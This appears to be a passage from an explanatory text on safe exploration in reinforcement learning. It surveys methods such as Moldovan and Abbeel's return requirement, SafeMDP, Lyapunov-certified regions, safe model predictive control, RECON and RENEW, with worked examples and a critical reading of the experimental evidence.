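Like the earlier example of the two slot machines, this argument assumes that the agent can always try again, which it cannot do if the first forest flight destroys the drone. This assumption is called ergodicity, meaning that the agent can reach any state from any other with suitable actions. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) note in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most exploration algorithms rely on ergodicity and that most physical systems lack it.

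They propose a third approach, in which the agent explores unfamiliar states only where it can probably return. Their example is a novice flying a model helicopter, who lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down, and stays low enough that it would still land safely if switched off.

### A cell that is safe to enter but not to leave

Moldovan and Abbeel's first experiments use grids in which every cell has a height from 1 to 5. A robot can drop down any cliff unharmed but can climb only one level at a time. It sees the heights of the cells around it. A grid of four cells is enough to show the difficulty, if the robot sees only the cells directly next to its own:

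| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| North | 3 (home) | 1 |
| South | 2 | Unknown |

From home, the robot can step south, or east into the pit. Neither step does damage, so a check for damage permits both. But the robot cannot climb from the pit at height 1 straight back to home at height 3. Its only other way out is through the unknown cell, and it can climb into that cell only if the height there is 1 or 2. If all five heights are equally likely, a robot that steps into the pit has a 40% chance of getting back home.

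The step south, by contrast, is reversible, because the robot can always climb from height 2 back to height 3. After taking it, the robot can also see the unknown cell. If that cell has height 2, the robot knows a complete way out of the pit: south to height 2, west to height 2 and north to height 3. It can therefore explore the pit without risk. If the cell has height 4, the robot knows to stay out of the pit.

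A robot in the pit may be able to sit there indefinitely without breaking any constraint. The pit would then be a control-invariant set, and a constraint on future density would allow the robot to enter if the recordings included enough examples of a robot sitting there. The return requirement is stricter because the robot must still be able to leave.

### Moldovan and Abbeel's return requirement

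Moldovan and Abbeel start from a belief, a probability distribution over all the dynamics that the environment might have. The agent explores with a policy π_o until someone calls it home at a random time T, and then switches to a return policy π_r. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is some π_r for which

Probability(the agent reaches home after T) ≥ δ.

The probability covers the agent's uncertainty about the environment as well as any randomness in it. A δ of 0.9 therefore allows a 10% chance of losing the agent.

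The requirement applies to policies rather than single actions because an action's safety depends on how often the policy uses it. Suppose an action carries a 1% risk of a fall that leaves the agent unable to return. With δ = 0.9, a policy may use the action ten times, for a 90.4% chance of getting home, but not eleven times, for 89.5%.

Planning with the average of the possible environments would not be enough either, because averaging replaces the agent's lack of knowledge with randomness. Suppose a door is equally likely to be always open or permanently locked. In the average environment, each push opens the door half the time, so ten pushes would get the agent out 99.9% of the time. But its actual chance of getting out is 50%, however often it pushes.

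Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to work in all cases. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is quick to check. It first finds the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that satisfies the condition. In one of their grids, the agent had a 0.8 probability of being able to return after a particular step, but the algorithm doubled the estimated chance of failure from 0.2 to 0.4 and so treated the probability of return as 0.6.

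They then simulated a rover on a map of Mars, an area of 2 km by 1 km divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so many moves were one-way. After 15,000 steps, its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, had fallen by the following amounts:

| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
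| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the constrained rovers learned more than twice as much. A rover that applied the δ = 0.98 constraint to the average terrain did as badly as the unconstrained one. The rover with δ = 0.70 learned far more than the one with δ = 0.98, so the results do not show that caution always helps exploration. Moldovan and Abbeel do not report how often rovers became unable to return at each value of δ.

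### Separating safety from return

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, simplify the problem by assuming that the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, learns about safety with a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction at every point together with a standard deviation that grows away from the data. The agent starts from a small set of states known to be safe and repeats these steps:

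1. It calculates a range of plausible safety values for each state from the measurements so far.
2. It keeps the states that satisfy the safety limit even at the bottom of the range.
3. Of these, it keeps those that it can reach from the previous safe set and from which it can return to that set through safe states.
4. Among the remaining states, it picks out those where a good measurement could prove further states safe. It goes to the one with the widest range and takes a measurement.

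Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre area of Martian terrain, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25 to be cautious. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area the rover could safely reach and never attempted an unsafe slope.

Removing one part of the method at a time shows what each part contributes. Without the return check, the rover never tried to climb a steep slope, but it quickly reached a place with no safe path to its next target. With the return check but no safety limit, it crossed the edge of a crater and eventually attempted a slope that was too steep. When it measured the most uncertain safe transition, whether or not this could enlarge the safe set, it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

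### Enlarging a certified region

A pendulum or a car has continuous states and unknown dynamics, so an algorithm cannot list the cells from which it can return. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues instead certify a region in which the current policy always brings the system back to a resting point. They assume the engineer has a Lyapunov function v for the system. If the policy lowers v from every state where v is at most c, except the resting point, the system never leaves that region and eventually returns to rest.

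The learned model is uncertain, so the algorithm calculates an upper limit for v in the next state. This limit is the predicted v plus a margin proportional to the Gaussian process's standard deviation. Learning then goes as follows:

1. The agent starts with a policy that is known to work in a small region around the resting point.
2. The algorithm improves the policy using the current model.
3. It finds the largest c for which the upper limit is below the present v, by a small margin, at every point of a fine grid covering the region.
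4. It lists the state-action pairs in the region for which the upper limit on the next v is at most c.
5. The agent goes to the pair on this list with the most uncertain outcome, takes the action, records the result and refits the model.

Because steps 3 and 4 apply different tests, the agent can try actions that it does not yet trust. Suppose v is 4 in the present state and c is 5. The model predicts that an action will bring v to 3.5, give or take 1, so the upper limit is 4.5. The policy cannot rely on this action to bring the system back, because v might rise from 4 to 4.5. But the agent may try it once, because the next state would still be inside the region, where the policy can take over. If further data reduce the margin to 0.3, the upper limit falls to 3.8 and the policy can use the action too.

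Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no recorded action takes the system out of the region from which it can return. They also prove that after a finite number of measurements the agent explores at least as much as an idealised learner that already knows, to within a chosen accuracy, the outcomes inside its safe set. The practical version lacks the second guarantee because the exact policy optimisation is intractable.

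The experiment used a simulated pendulum balanced upright, with a motor too weak to bring it back upright once it tilted beyond a certain angle. The starting model had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger than at the start and still lay inside the true region. The final policy performed far better than the initial one, and the pendulum never fell during learning. But a pendulum has only two state dimensions, and the fine grid in step 3 quickly becomes unmanageable as dimensions are added.

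### Ending every plan in a safe set

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, avoid having to certify a large region. The engineer supplies a small safe set and a backup controller that keeps the system inside it. For a car, the set might be driving slowly in the middle of a lane. The agent may leave the set only if it has a plan that brings it back.

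1. The planner looks for a sequence of T control steps. For each step it calculates an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that contains the true state with high probability.
2. Every ellipsoid has to satisfy the constraints, and the last one has to lie entirely inside the safe set.
3. If the planner finds such a plan, the agent executes the first step and plans again.
4. If it finds none, the agent carries on with the previous plan. When that plan ends, the agent is back in the safe set and the backup controller takes over.

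The fourth step prevents the failure on the number line, where the agent ran out of permitted plans after its first move to the right. Fink's terminal constraint worked in the same way but relied on an exact model. Koller and colleagues allow for model error by requiring the entire final ellipsoid to fit inside the safe set.

The ellipsoids grow with each step, which limits how long a plan can be. Suppose the first extends 0.05 in each direction, each later one extends twice as far as the one before, and the safe set extends 0.5. The fourth ellipsoid extends 0.4 and can fit, but the fifth extends 0.8 and cannot. A shorter plan ends with a smaller ellipsoid but cannot take the agent as far from the safe set. To slow the growth, each control step includes feedback that corrects deviations from the plan.

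Koller and colleagues tried plans of one to five steps on a simulated pendulum, starting from 25 measurements inside the safe set. With one-step plans, the agent learned little because it could move only one step outside the set. Four-step plans gave the best results. Five-step plans made the agent too cautious at first, although long plans became more useful as the model improved.

The return plan can differ from the plan the agent hopes to carry out. In a second version, the planner also made a five-step plan for gathering information, and only the first step of the two plans had to match. The agent gathered more information this way for every length of return plan except a single step. The paper reports information gained but gives no separate count of falls. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*,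 later applied the method to a cart that balances a pole under safety constraints.

### Assumptions that data cannot confirm

The guarantees for SafeMDP and for the two pendulum methods depend on an assumed limit on how quickly the unknown function can change. Without it, the agent could learn nothing about neighbouring states from a measurement, and could never prove a new state safe. Measurements can show that the assumed limit is too low, but not that it is high enough. Even if heights measured one metre apart never differ by more than 0.3 metres, there may be a narrow crevasse between two of the measurements. The engineer therefore has to justify the limit from knowledge of the terrain or machine.

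The method also assumes an initial safe set. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable set and backup controller are difficult to find for general systems. For their pendulum, they took the set from the true dynamics, which would be unknown on a real machine. An engineer could test a proposed set by running the machine, but a failed test could cause the damage the method is meant to prevent.

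The experiments also used narrower margins than the theory requires. Berkenkamp and colleagues set the margin at two standard deviations, as did Koller and colleagues, and Turchetta and colleagues fixed a similar constant. For a 5% risk of failure over 525 measurements, the formula in Turchetta and colleagues' proof would make the ranges hundreds of times as wide as those they used. They explain that they aimed for safety in each round rather than over all rounds together.

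That difference can be large. A normally distributed error exceeds two standard deviations in the dangerous direction 2.3% of the time, so over 50 independent checks the chance of at least one such error is 68%. Errors at neighbouring states are not independent, and an error does not always cause a failure, so the real risk in these experiments was probably much lower. But the evidence for that lower risk comes from a few simulations without failures, not from the theorems.

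### Optimism about reward and pessimism about safety

More recent methods apply optimism and pessimism to different parts of the same plan. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that is optimistic about the unknown dynamics when it looks for informative or rewarding behaviour, and pessimistic when it checks whether a plan satisfies the safety constraints. Suppose three plausible models predict rewards of 8, 10 and 14 for a drone's route, and clearances of 0.5, 1 and 2 metres from the nearest tree. Such an agent would value the route at 14 but check its safety using the 0.5-metre clearance.

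As and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe during learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time, again under regularity assumptions on the dynamics and constraints. They also built a practical version that can learn from camera images, and report that it matched or exceeded the best earlier methods on difficult exploration tasks in standard simulated benchmarks while staying safe during learning.

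*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the worst case over all plausible models with a finite sample of models, and a policy has to satisfy the constraints in every one. If a policy would be unsafe in 10% of the plausible models, the chance that it is safe in every sampled model is 35% with ten independent samples and 0.5% with 50. When the models are Gaussian processes, the method guarantees safety with high probability. The agent explores only when the policy that looks best would not provide enough information.

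The paper also tests the method on hardware, using a small car that had to drive to a goal behind an obstacle made of tyres. The car started with a policy trained on earlier data and then continued learning in the real world. The researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds and measured safety throughout learning by the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions. The car learned to reach the goal without a collision. But it learned in episodes, and the paper leaves learning without episodes to future work. If the experimenters reset the car before each episode, it never has to find its own way back, as a rover on Mars would.

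### Exploring where a policy can recover

Chen and colleagues apply the idea of a way back to imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. Their method, RECON, builds on CMIL, a 2024 method that trains a cautious policy inside a learned model by penalising disagreement between the networks of an ensemble. CMIL also collects new data with this policy, so it rarely visits the states just outside the demonstrations. But a gust or a delay can push the agent into those states, and it then has to get back.

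RECON trains a second policy, the explorer, only to collect data:

1. The explorer simulates a short run inside the learned model.
2. From the last state, the main policy simulates five more steps.
3. A network trained to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's scores the last three of these steps. The best score becomes G, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the main policy can recover.
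4. The explorer receives a bonus of 10 × U × G, where U is the ensemble's disagreement. The main policy instead receives a penalty of 10 × U.

In a real episode of 500 steps, the explorer controls 15 periods of ten steps each and the main policy controls the rest. Only the main policy is used after training. The table compares the main policies that CMIL and RECON produced, with and without a delay that was absent from training. The first two rows show total reward and the others show success rates.

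| Task | CMIL | RECON | CMIL, delay | RECON, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 906 | 909 | 409 | 596 |
| Walker | 421 | 594 | 133 | 185 |
| Open a drawer | 100% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| Close a tap | 30% | 70% | 5% | 85% |
| Press a handle | 75% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Hammer a nail | 0% | 3% | 8% | 26% |
| U-shaped maze | 40% | 45% | 37% | 44% |
| Point maze | 41% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

The averages come from three seeds, so some of the differences may be due to chance. For example, RECON closed the tap more often with the delay than without it, although a delay should make the task harder. The large gains in the point maze are more convincing because RECON also did much better there under noise and sudden pushes. The model's error over 15 simulated steps near the expert's behaviour fell by 7% to 38% in six of the eight tasks and barely changed in the other two.

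Removing G from the bonus left the explorer seeking only uncertainty and worsened later performance, most clearly for the walker and the point maze. This supports exploring near recoverable states, at least for learning a particular task efficiently.

The evidence on safety is much weaker. Chen and colleagues report rewards, success rates and model errors, but not how often the agent failed while exploring. Their method also rewards being able to return rather than requiring it. A state with U = 0.05 and G = 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.10, while one with U = 0.01 and G = 0.9 gets 0.09, so the explorer would prefer the state from which recovery looks less likely. And G comes from simulating the unfamiliar states with the same model that the explorer is trying to correct. Predicted and actual recovery were strongly correlated in their tests, but they acknowledge that better estimates are needed farther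 from the data.

### Correcting the model without going there

An agent can sometimes correct its model of a region without visiting it, because a person can see that a prediction is wrong. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people pairs of simulated trajectories and asking which is more physically realistic. Choosing between a trajectory that goes through a wall and one that goes round it requires no expertise. The question has to be about realism rather than success, because the trajectory through the wall reaches the goal sooner and a person judging success might prefer it.

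Let ℓ(σ) be the log-probability that the learned model gives to a trajectory σ. The method assumes that a person prefers σ₀ to σ₁ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀))),

and adjusts the model to make the recorded answers as likely as possible. If ℓ is −4 for the trajectory through the wall and −6 for the one round it, the model implies that people will prefer the first 88% of the time. Each answer to the contrary reduces the probability that the model gives to passing through walls. RENEW starts more of its simulated trajectories where an ensemble disagrees, and repeats the cycle after each round of training.

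Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this on models of simulated mazes, using 1,600 answers per model. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, RENEW raised the share of transitions the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when starting points were chosen uniformly. In mazes of 20 by 20 cells, it raised the share from 87.9% to 94.9%, compared with 93.2% for uniform choice. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, while uniform choice made it worse.

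Answers of this kind carry little information. When a model was learned from scratch, it took about a million of them to match 1,000 recorded transitions, and they came from a program that knew the true dynamics, not from people. The maze results measure prediction error and ensemble disagreement, not whether a planner stopped exploiting the model. The model still predicted 5% of transitions incorrectly, and a planner that searches for shortcuts may well find one of those errors.

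The agent does not fail while learning from this form of repair, because it does not move. But the method can correct only mistakes that people can recognise, and the researchers aim it at obvious ones, such as objects that pass through walls. A person can reject a simulation in which a rover drives through a boulder, but cannot tell from one how well the rover's wheels will grip soil that nobody has driven on.
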